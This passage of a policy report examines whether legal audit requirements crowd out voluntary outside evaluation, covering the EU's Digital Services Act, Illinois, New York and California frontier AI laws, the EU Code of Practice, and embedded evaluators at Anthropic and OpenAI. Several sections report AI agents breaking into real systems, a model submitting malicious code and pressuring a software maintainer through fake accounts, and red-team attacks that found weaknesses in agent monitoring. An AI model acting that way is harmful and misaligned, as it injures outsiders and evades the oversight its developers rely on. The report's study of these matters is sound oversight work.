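The fine shows that the Commission is prepared to defend the researchers' right, but it came more than two years after that right took effect. A researcher whom a platform turns away may have run out of funding by then. The audits have been more dependable because the law obliges a platform to pay for one whether or not anyone asks, but the platform chooses the auditor and can influence the benchmarks.

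### Did the DSA displace voluntary scrutiny?

The DSA's audits give no direct evidence of crowding out, because a platform's first compulsory report does not show what outside work it had commissioned before. A platform might have ended a broad study of its effects on children to pay for the audit, or it might never have planned such a study. Nearly all the audit opinions were negative, but they assess compliance with the Act, so they do not show how much other scrutiny platforms accept.

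There is some evidence that platforms reduced voluntary access to data before researchers could use the new right to non-public data. Groves and colleagues noted in early 2024 that Reddit had started charging for the interface outsiders use to collect its data, and that some other companies had closed theirs. If platforms did this because they expected Article 40 to replace the older arrangements, that would be crowding out. But they also had commercial motives, such as making AI companies pay for training data, and the changes affected users outside the EU too.

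Researchers could use the DSA's timetable to test whether mandatory audits crowd out voluntary work. The first 19 services had their first audits in 2024, and another four had theirs in 2025. Researchers could list the voluntary outside audits and research agreements that each service had before and after it came under the Act. If voluntary work fell at the first 19 services in 2024 but held steady at the other four until 2025, the requirement would be a likelier cause than an industry-wide change. Four services are too few for a firm conclusion, though, and platforms do not have to publish their old agreements.

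## What frontier AI laws require of outside evaluation

By December 2026, three American states had passed laws aimed at frontier AI developers, and the European Union had rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Only Illinois required an outside audit (Levi, Ridgway et al., *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), and its first audits are not due until 2028. California and New York require developers to disclose the extent to which they use outside evaluators, but do not require them to use any.

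### The Illinois audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The revenue test excludes well-funded start-ups that have trained a frontier model but sell little.

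These developers must publish a safety framework, a document describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The Act counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides when a model's abilities have become dangerous and how it uses outsiders to assess the risks.

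A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the audit's results. These rules prevent a developer from paying for a favourable verdict, but it can still replace a critical auditor, as X did under the Digital Services Act.

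The auditor must have worked with experts in frontier-model safety and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI has no such standards yet. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, trade groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress therefore opposed the audit as premature, while Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the bill. The center replies that everyone has until 2028 to prepare, and suggests that the state's emergency management agency could publish non-binding guidance on what an adequate audit involves. If the agency doesn't, the first few audits will probably set the standard, and developers will have chosen the auditors.

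Auditors may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. The developer can require them to read the materials on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The Act gives auditors no express right to test a model, so an auditor might read the results of a dangerous-capability test without being able to repeat it.

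The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may make the redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must normally explain them. The attorney general and the emergency management agency can request the report, but the developer may make the same redactions in the copy it gives them.

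The report must also describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information they reviewed. This could limit crowding out by letting outsiders see how deep an audit went. A developer could presumably hire one team to both do the required audit and test its models, and the published report would show the extra testing.

Only the attorney general can sue under the Act. Violations include skipping the audit and failing to follow the developer's own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Even for the smallest company covered, the first penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue.

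### Keeping a promise and building a safe model

The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer has followed the Act and its own framework. The Act does not require the auditor to decide whether the framework is good enough or the model is safe, so a developer can do well in the audit even if its safety is poor.

Suppose Developer A promises that outside experts will spend four weeks testing every new model for its ability to help make a biological weapon, but gives them only three weeks before one release. Developer B promises only to consider outside testing, and after considering it, releases an equally capable model without any. A's auditor may have to report a material deviation, and A could face a penalty, while B's auditor has no deviation to report because B did what it promised. Anyone who compared only the audit results would trust B more, even though only A had outside experts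 test its model.

Some real commitments are almost as loose as B's. The NYU Stern Center quotes one framework's statement that "we may also solicit external expert input", and no auditor could find the company in breach of that statement.

Crowding out might therefore appear first in what developers promise. Developer A could keep giving its experts four weeks but change its framework to promise only "appropriate" testing. Its models would be tested as thoroughly as before, at least for a while. But A could later cut the testing without violating its framework, and the auditor would not count the cut as a failure.

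Other parts of the Act make this harder. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change, so outsiders can see when it weakens a promise. When it releases a model, it must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. A $1 million penalty is too small to make a large company rewrite its framework, but the embarrassment of a published failure might be enough.

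It will be hard to tell whether the Illinois audit has made developers' frameworks vaguer. California, New York and Illinois all penalise large developers for breaking their own frameworks, but only Illinois also requires an audit. A developer that softened its promises in 2027 might be preparing for that audit, or it might want to reduce its legal risk in the other two states.

Outsiders could also learn more about safety from the audit than the example of the two developers suggests. The audit covers all of Section 10 of the Act, which also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To check a developer's claim that a model poses little risk, a conscientious auditor would have to examine the evidence for it. An auditor could also compare the published summary of a risk assessment with the assessment itself, and might catch a developer that had left out a worrying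 result.

However, the ban does not apply to statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith. An auditor could check only that the developer had some reasonable basis for its claim. American auditors in the 1930s moved towards narrower questions that were safer to answer, and the Illinois Act makes it easy for AI auditors to start with such questions.

### The audits that New York and California dropped

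New York nearly required a more demanding audit. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, initially contained an audit clause, in March 2025, much like the one Illinois later adopted. Both clauses require a developer to hire an outsider every year to audit its compliance with "the requirements of this section".

The first New York bill would have banned developers from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and would have required appropriate safeguards. An auditor checking compliance would have had to consider whether the model was safe enough to release. Section 10 of the Illinois Act contains no such ban, so the Illinois audit clause, though very similar, holds developers to a much lower minimum standard. The New York bill would also have let the attorney general see the unredacted audit report.

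The version of the bill that the New York State Senate printed on 3 June 2025 still included the audit requirement. The next version, printed on 9 June, did not, and both houses passed the bill on 12 June, according to the legislative history in Plural Policy's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* (2025). Legislators therefore removed the requirement before either house voted, although the NYU Stern Center writes that New York initially passed it and later removed it. The requirement had raised concerns about its cost and effectiveness, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*.

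Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to further changes. She complained that the bill imposed broad duties without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It omits the earlier ban on unreasonably risky releases and lowers the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million in the 3 June version to $1 million.

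Under the final Act, a large developer's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Each time the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that used none can apparently comply by saying so. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that a developer satisfies the Act equally well by using rigorous evaluators or "cursory tick-box consultants".

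The objection is right about the legal minimum. But developers in New York will still choose whether to use outside evaluators, so disclosing that choice can preserve the signal that a compulsory audit might destroy. The signal's value depends largely on how much detail developers give, because "External experts tested the model" could describe two days of work or two months.

The Act sets up an office within New York's Department of Financial Services that can make rules and consider additional reporting requirements. The office could, for example, require developers to name their evaluators and to state how much time the evaluators had and what they could test. Its power seems too narrow to bring back the audit requirement, but a 2026 bill in the New York State Senate would add a yearly outside check.

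California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the same frameworks and model reports as New York's final law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It therefore also requires disclosure of outside evaluators' involvement. Like New York's law, SB 53 was scaled back. Earlier drafts would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement on 2 September 2025, according to the policy memo *AI Audits*.

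*AI Audits* argues that without a recurring outside check, regulators in both states have to rely on the developer's own documents and may find out about a problem only after it has caused harm. Even if a developer discloses that it used outside evaluators, the regulator may still have no independent confirmation that the developer followed its framework.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must evaluate the model and reduce the risks, but the Act does not require an outside evaluator. The Act does require outside audits for certain "high-risk" uses of AI, such as some medical and safety products.

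The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, sets out more detailed expectations. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the Act. *AI Audits* notes that signing offers more legal certainty than an improvised approach, though it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. The evaluators should have adequate access and resources, and the developer should not interfere with their work. The Code allows two main exceptions. The first applies if the model is about as safe as, or safer than, an earlier one whose risks the developer has already assessed. The second applies if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators but could not appoint any,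 in which case it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

The developer includes the evaluators' findings in a report to the Commission's AI Office, or explains why there are none. The Code also recommends regular outside reviews of the developer's security. After release, developers that have signed the Code should give some independent evaluators free access to the model, but each developer sets the criteria for choosing them.

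External evaluation under the Code goes further than the Illinois audit because the evaluators test the model itself, but two exceptions could weaken it considerably. One applies when a new model is as safe as an older one. The developer makes the initial judgement, and has a commercial reason to conclude that the new model is as safe. The other applies when the developer can't find qualified evaluators. That is sensible while few people can do this work, but a developer in a hurry has little reason to search hard. The AI Office would need to challenge weak excuses under both exceptions.

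By 1 September 2025, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the commitments on outside evaluation. Meta had announced in July that it would not sign. A developer that does not sign must still comply with the AI Act and prove its compliance another way.

### The Commission's power to evaluate a model

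The Commission can also evaluate a model itself under Article 92 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2026. It may do so when the developer's documents are not enough to judge whether the developer has complied, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Commission's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work and may request access to the model, including its source code.

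A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum is $300 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

The Commission may choose not to use this power, but the developer cannot choose the evaluator or negotiate the power away, as a home seller can by persuading a buyer to waive an inspection. To use the power effectively, the Commission needs staff or contractors who can find problems that the developer's own specialists missed.

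This arrangement is unlikely to crowd out voluntary evaluation, because a developer cannot use an official evaluation that may never happen to justify skipping its own. The developer might commission more outside evaluation, since convincing evidence would give the Commission less reason to investigate.

### How high the floors are

The table classifies each provision by what it requires and gives the least outside evaluation that would satisfy it.

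| Provision | Type | In force from | Compliance floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Mandated evaluation | January 2028 for audits | A yearly audit of the developer's compliance, with no required test of the model |
| New York RAISE Act | Mandated disclosure | January 2027 | No outside evaluation |
| California SB 53 | Mandated disclosure | January 2026 | No outside evaluation |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary commitment that helps prove legal compliance | August 2025 | Outside tests of the model for developers that sign, unless an exception applies |
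| Article 92 of the AI Act | Mandated option, held by the Commission | August 2026 | No outside evaluation unless the Commission starts one |

Illinois sets a fairly high minimum standard for procedures but a very low one for model safety. A developer that already pays outsiders to test its models cannot use those tests to comply, because they do not show whether it kept its commitments. It needs both the audit and the tests, so the law gives it no direct reason to drop the tests. The audit could still reduce the amount or quality of testing if it takes up the time of the same few specialists.

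Public misunderstanding could do more damage, because customers could take "independently audited" to mean that a model is safe, much as English home buyers mistook mortgage valuations for surveys. A developer would then get much of the reputational benefit of deep testing from an audit that included none. The Illinois Act does not require the report to warn readers of this limit, whereas Ohio's home disclosure form includes a similar warning about inspections.

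### Federal attempts to override state laws

Federal opposition to state AI laws may prevent the first Illinois audit from taking place. In mid-2025 Congress considered stopping states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, but dropped the idea after objections from members of the majority party and defenders of states' rights, according to *AI Audits*. President Donald Trump then issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation, shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, though it cannot repeal them itself.

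Congress had not passed a comparable safety law when Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. He said Congress and the president should do so but had been "unwilling" (Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

A developer may comply with the Illinois Act by following a federal rule that the state has approved, but the state can approve only a rule that requires outside audits substantially equivalent to its own. A federal law that required only disclosure would therefore not release developers from the audit unless Congress explicitly overrode the state's law.

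The uncertainty may affect how much developers do before 2028, because those that expect Congress to step in have a reason to put off preparing for the audit. Similarly, fewer small American companies paid for a check of their internal controls after Congress exempted them.

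## Evaluation that frontier AI developers accept voluntarily

None of the American laws requires outsiders to test a frontier model, but the leading developers already allow it, and some of these testers now work inside the companies. As with public companies before 1934, a legal minimum could therefore displace existing checks. How much it could displace depends on how deep those checks are and how easily a developer can end them.

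### Four levels of depth

Brundage and colleagues base their AI Assurance Levels on how long auditors work, what they can see and what they do with that access.

| Level | Time | What auditors can see | What auditors do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through an ordinary interface, its written reasoning, and a few internal documents | Test for dangerous abilities, with safety filters on and off, and interview key staff |
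| 2 (moderate) | Months at least | Some of the workings of the main models, training and testing logs, and records of decisions and past incidents | Repeat some of the company's own tests, check for models that underperform on purpose, and interview staff in several departments |
| 3 (high) | Several years | The full workings of all models and detailed records of computing use | Investigate anything that concerns them |
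| 4 (very high) | Continuous | All the company's systems, hardware and decision-making | Look for deliberate deception, as if verifying a treaty |

At the first two levels, an auditor may catch honest mistakes but is less likely to catch fraud. Brundage and colleagues recommend level one as a baseline for frontier AI and level two as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected level two to be achievable by the middle of that year. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would benefit from more demand for audits.

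One paper found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had no more access than an ordinary customer. Developers' reports on new models often left out how outsiders had tested the models, and sometimes did not name the evaluators. Even a sound evaluation of one model can mislead if the developer is using a riskier one internally, a problem the paper calls "portfolio blindness".

### Tests before release

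OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4, which it released in 2023. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said that the British and American government institutes and three private organisations had tested its o3 model before release. The private organisations included METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do without human help, and Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers.

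The government institutes are now called the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They do not rely on developers for their income, so they are more independent than an auditor the developer pays. According to Brundage and colleagues, some developers have also let government institutes read internal documents and the reasoning a model writes before it answers. But at the end of 2025 participation was voluntary, so a developer could refuse access to its next model. Governments also struggle to hire enough specialists and to keep up with the technology. An April 2026 issue of the newsletter Transformer was headlined *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

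Government tests can still reveal serious problems. In July 2026 the British institute gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity task with internet access and without its usual safeguards. The institute reported that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, but said that no harm resulted. Because the model's dangerous behaviour reached someone outside the test, government evaluators need careful controls of their own.

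A test just before release can also come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as employees while a company develops its models. Apollo would gain work from this, but its point about timing is sound.

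### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". According to a Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues.

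METR will publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

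This goes well beyond level one and includes much of what level two requires, such as long-term access, internal documents and conversations with staff. It would come closer to level three if METR could investigate anything it chose, including the full workings of every model.

Anthropic compares the researchers to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. But a bank cannot remove its examiners, while METR has no legal protection against removal. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR had too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR had. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the terms, which rule out a veto but do not give METR a legal right to stay.

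Gyges also questions METR's independence, quoting METR's acknowledgement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Funding may be less of a problem, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But donations would not restore METR's access to Anthropic's internal records if Anthropic withdrew it.

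According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, but says that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work (Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic gives METR more access and broader rights to publish than it gives its other evaluators.

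### Four pilots at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will examine whether models try to undermine human control and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will assess OpenAI's own tests for faults such as deception. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models.

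All four can publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will disclose what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. The public report could therefore be favourable even if the full report contains worrying results about an internal model.

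According to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI cannot ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

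| Evaluator | Access | Independence | Right to publish | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six researchers, with access close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | A nonprofit with social ties to AI companies | No veto, and redactions only in narrow categories | Anthropic can withdraw access |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and staff | Has done joint research with OpenAI | Two reports, subject to redactions | Expires unless OpenAI agrees to more |
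| METR at OpenAI | Records and model versions from one large training run | Sets its own priorities within that run | Subject to redactions and delays | OpenAI controls further access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a few models and selected internal tests | Takes no payment, but OpenAI approves its staff | Nothing on internal-only models | Expires, with a larger assessment planned for early 2027 |
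| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal workings of models | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Will publish some findings | OpenAI controls further access |
| Government institutes | Models before release, and sometimes internal documents | Public bodies | Varies, under mostly confidential terms | The developer can decline the next test |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that the assessors could not read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve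 OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would discourage employees who want to report a problem quietly.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The pilots may well lead to more, but for now they give outsiders much less freedom than METR has at Anthropic. If METR's six researchers at Anthropic work full time, they will provide 72 person-months of scrutiny in a year, compared with 24 from Apollo's whole pilot.

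### What outsiders found

METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models since October 2025. Brundage and colleagues count the first of these reviews among the earliest level-one audits. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion in May but thought the report's evidence was inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a survey as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone, but it was persuaded by its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports of automated research.

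METR was more critical of the section of Anthropic's August report on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low as of July. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the case for low risk will weaken as the models improve.

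Examples that Anthropic had removed from the public report led them to conclude that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

METR published this review five days after Anthropic announced the new access, but had done the work earlier. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed it but did not redact anything. The review is therefore good evidence that METR will criticise a company that controls its access, but it does not show what METR will find with much deeper access.

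A second assessment, published on 5 November, went deeper. METR used extensive internal data to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to NPR, METR's findings have raised concern that leading companies are close to having AI build more powerful AI by itself.

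Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but, according to METR, redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. It had the right to redact anything non-public, a much broader right than the one it had announced in October. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss and said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might therefore have interpreted it differently.

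Redactions sometimes matter less than this. Anthropic made five in an earlier risk report, and METR (2026) judged that publishing the missing passages would not have significantly improved the public's understanding of the risk. But evaluators with deeper access see more confidential information, so they can publish a smaller share of their evidence. Readers then have to rely more on the evaluators' judgement, which makes the evaluators' independence more important.

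Some of the most useful findings came from attempts to break a company's defences. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. In October it reported that a similar exercise at OpenAI had also revealed new weaknesses. The companies could fix these without publishing the details.

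Preparing for an outside evaluation can also reveal problems the company has missed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 records of its models' activity for cases where a model broke into real computer systems during tests, and found three. While gathering records to share with METR in August, it noticed a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth case (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

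The Illinois audit would require little of this work. An auditor might have to check whether a model had crossed a threshold in the developer's own framework. But a developer could still pass the audit if it stopped letting outsiders attack its monitoring system or review its evidence on misalignment.

### Why developers agree to it

Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but cannot publish everything relevant, because some of it would help competitors or malicious users. An outside evaluator can study the secret material and publish a conclusion. This explains why a developer might use outside evaluators, but not why both companies gave them more access within a few weeks of each other.

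Recent incidents are a more likely reason for the timing. Altman made his promise after details of the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed people in the field. In July, Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models. Both companies had reason to fear that people would no longer accept their assurances about safety.

The companies were also competing with each other. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every frontier developer to accept embedded evaluators, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. According to Mowshowitz, Altman made his promise in response. If one leading company opens itself to scrutiny, outsiders may wonder what the other is hiding. The careful borrowers in the earlier example had the same reason to buy a deeper audit.

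Government pressure also mattered. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presented its pilots as a way to keep its commitments under the accord. The accord does not seem to set a required depth for this work, since both METR's broad access at Anthropic and Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI were compatible with it.

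Developers may also hope to influence future laws. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a draft federal bill by Anthropic that leaked in October would have overridden a good deal of state law. A company that wants Congress to replace state rules has a reason to show that it already accepts scrutiny. Anthropic also filed to go public that month, and investors may want an outside assessment of the risks. Business customers may want one too, but there is less evidence that they have demanded embedded evaluators.

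A legal minimum would affect these motives differently. A developer that uses evaluators to find weaknesses would still benefit from them after the law took effect. One that wants to look more careful than its rivals would also have a reason to continue, if outsiders could tell a deep evaluation from the required one. But a developer that accepts evaluators mainly to prevent regulation would lose that reason once the law passed. The public announcements do not show how much each motive matters, so they are a poor guide to which evaluations would continue.

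### After the Illinois law

Illinois enacted its audit requirement in July 2026, and the two largest voluntary arrangements followed in October and November. The timing alone does not show that the law encouraged deeper evaluation, though it may have. Developers might have wanted to learn how to work with outsiders before their first compulsory audit, just as some American companies had their controls checked before they were required to.

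But the incidents, Amodei's proposal and the White House Accord all came in the same few months, and any of them could have produced these arrangements without the law. Voluntary evaluation was also growing before Illinois acted. METR had reviewed three of Anthropic's risk reports by May 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* also assessed the risks from AI agents working inside four developers, which gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

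Voluntary evaluation has grown, but crowding out is still possible, because the companies might have admitted even more outside researchers if they had not also expected to pay for a state audit. It is also too early for the most likely kind of crowding out, since no developer needs an audit before 2028 and none can yet use one as a substitute for voluntary evaluation.

Researchers could use the agreements as a baseline for a later test by recording how many people each evaluator has inside a company, what they may see and how much they can publish. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, a year before the first Illinois audits. If access grew during 2027 and then shrank at several developers once the audits began, that would suggest crowding out. The evidence would be stronger if the companies had no other obvious reason to cut back, such as a leak.

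METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public AI models and had later probed its systems. METR believed the attackers had not reached sensitive information. A more serious breach could lead a developer to restrict evaluators' access for security reasons unrelated to the law.

### Developers with less outside evaluation

Four developers took part in METR's exercise in early 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Meta had declined to sign the EU's Code of Practice, so its participation shows that a company can reject a formal commitment and still admit outside evaluators. xAI had signed the Code's safety chapter but did not take part, which does not prove that it refused. It may have used other evaluators.

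Outside evaluation is still concentrated in a few companies, as Brundage and colleagues found at the end of 2025. All the company reviews and pre-release tests that METR lists among its work concern Anthropic or OpenAI. If a developer publishes its model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), anyone can test the model without permission. But outsiders still cannot see how the company trained it, which models it uses internally or how it responds to warnings.

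The same audit law could increase scrutiny at one developer and reduce it at another. If a developer has let in few evaluators, a required audit has little to displace, and even the narrow Illinois audit could give outsiders their first look at its internal records. Anthropic already gives METR more access than the law requires, so a cut to the legal minimum would be a large loss.

It could also do both by drawing on the same small group of experts. METR already works with Anthropic and OpenAI, and Illinois requires auditors to have worked with specialists in frontier-model safety. If a developer new to outside evaluation hired two of the six METR researchers at Anthropic for its mandatory audit, Anthropic would lose a third of the team without choosing to. The money that Anthropic and Accenture plan to spend could ease this shortage, but only if it is used to train new evaluators rather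 than hire existing ones.

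## Requiring the evaluation or the option to evaluate frontier AI

Illinois requires frontier developers to have outside audits, though these mainly cover their procedures. The European Union has given the Commission the power to evaluate a model and researchers a right to platform data under Article 40, but neither is required to use these options.

### The case for a requirement

Most of the people a dangerous model could harm have no contract with its developer, so they cannot demand an evaluation. Customers and investors have more bargaining power, but they would bear only part of the harm.

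Suppose an evaluation costs $2 million and has a 5% chance of finding a fault that would otherwise cause $200 million of damage. It prevents $10 million of damage on average, so it is well worth doing. But an insurer that would have to cover a tenth of the damage would save only $1 million on average, so it won't pay for the evaluation. Nor will anyone else who would bear less than a fifth of the damage. If several such parties have the option to evaluate, each may also wait for another to do it.

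Competition is another reason for a requirement. A developer that holds back a model for a month of outside testing may lose customers to rivals that don't. Developers might all prefer that everyone test, yet each has a reason to skip testing, just as home buyers waive inspections to win a house. A requirement removes the disadvantage of testing among the developers it covers.

An option may also go unused because its holder doesn't know when to use it. If a developer uses a dangerous model only internally, outsiders may see no sign of trouble until it is too late.

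Anthropic has moved towards supporting a requirement. In 2024 it expected outside testing to become a legal requirement eventually, but wanted companies, governments and academics to try out methods first, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a requirement that a qualified third party test every model above a certain amount of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers. Amodei wants the government to block or reverse the release of models that fail, and compares this to the regulation of aircraft. Anthropic already accepts a lot of outside scrutiny, so a requirement would probably burden its rivals more.

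### The case for an option

Methods for evaluating AI change faster than legislators can rewrite rules. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, point out that in less than a year ChatGPT gained a new underlying model, the ability to interpret images and a tool for creating them. In early 2023, programmers built AutoGPT, which used several copies of a language model to carry out multi-step plans. Developers had not tested for this, because people assumed that a model that only produced text could not do it. A law passed the year before could have locked in tests that missed the new risk, whereas someone with the option to evaluate could have ordered a different test at once.

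An option to evaluate also makes better use of scarce evaluators. Suppose there are 12 qualified specialists and six developers, and a thorough evaluation takes a team of six half a year. If the law requires the same evaluation of every developer every year, each developer gets two specialists for the year, which may be too few to find anything serious. A regulator with an option could send a full team to four developers a year and return to the most worrying ones more often. If it chose the four at random, each developer would have a one in three chance of being skipped in any year, but only about a 4% chance of being skipped three years in a row.

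A fixed test gives developers a reason to do the minimum. They know what it covers, so they can train a model to pass it and do little about other dangers. In New York, for example, auditors seldom tested hiring software for bias against groups that the law did not list. Someone with the option to evaluate a model can run a test the developer has not prepared for.

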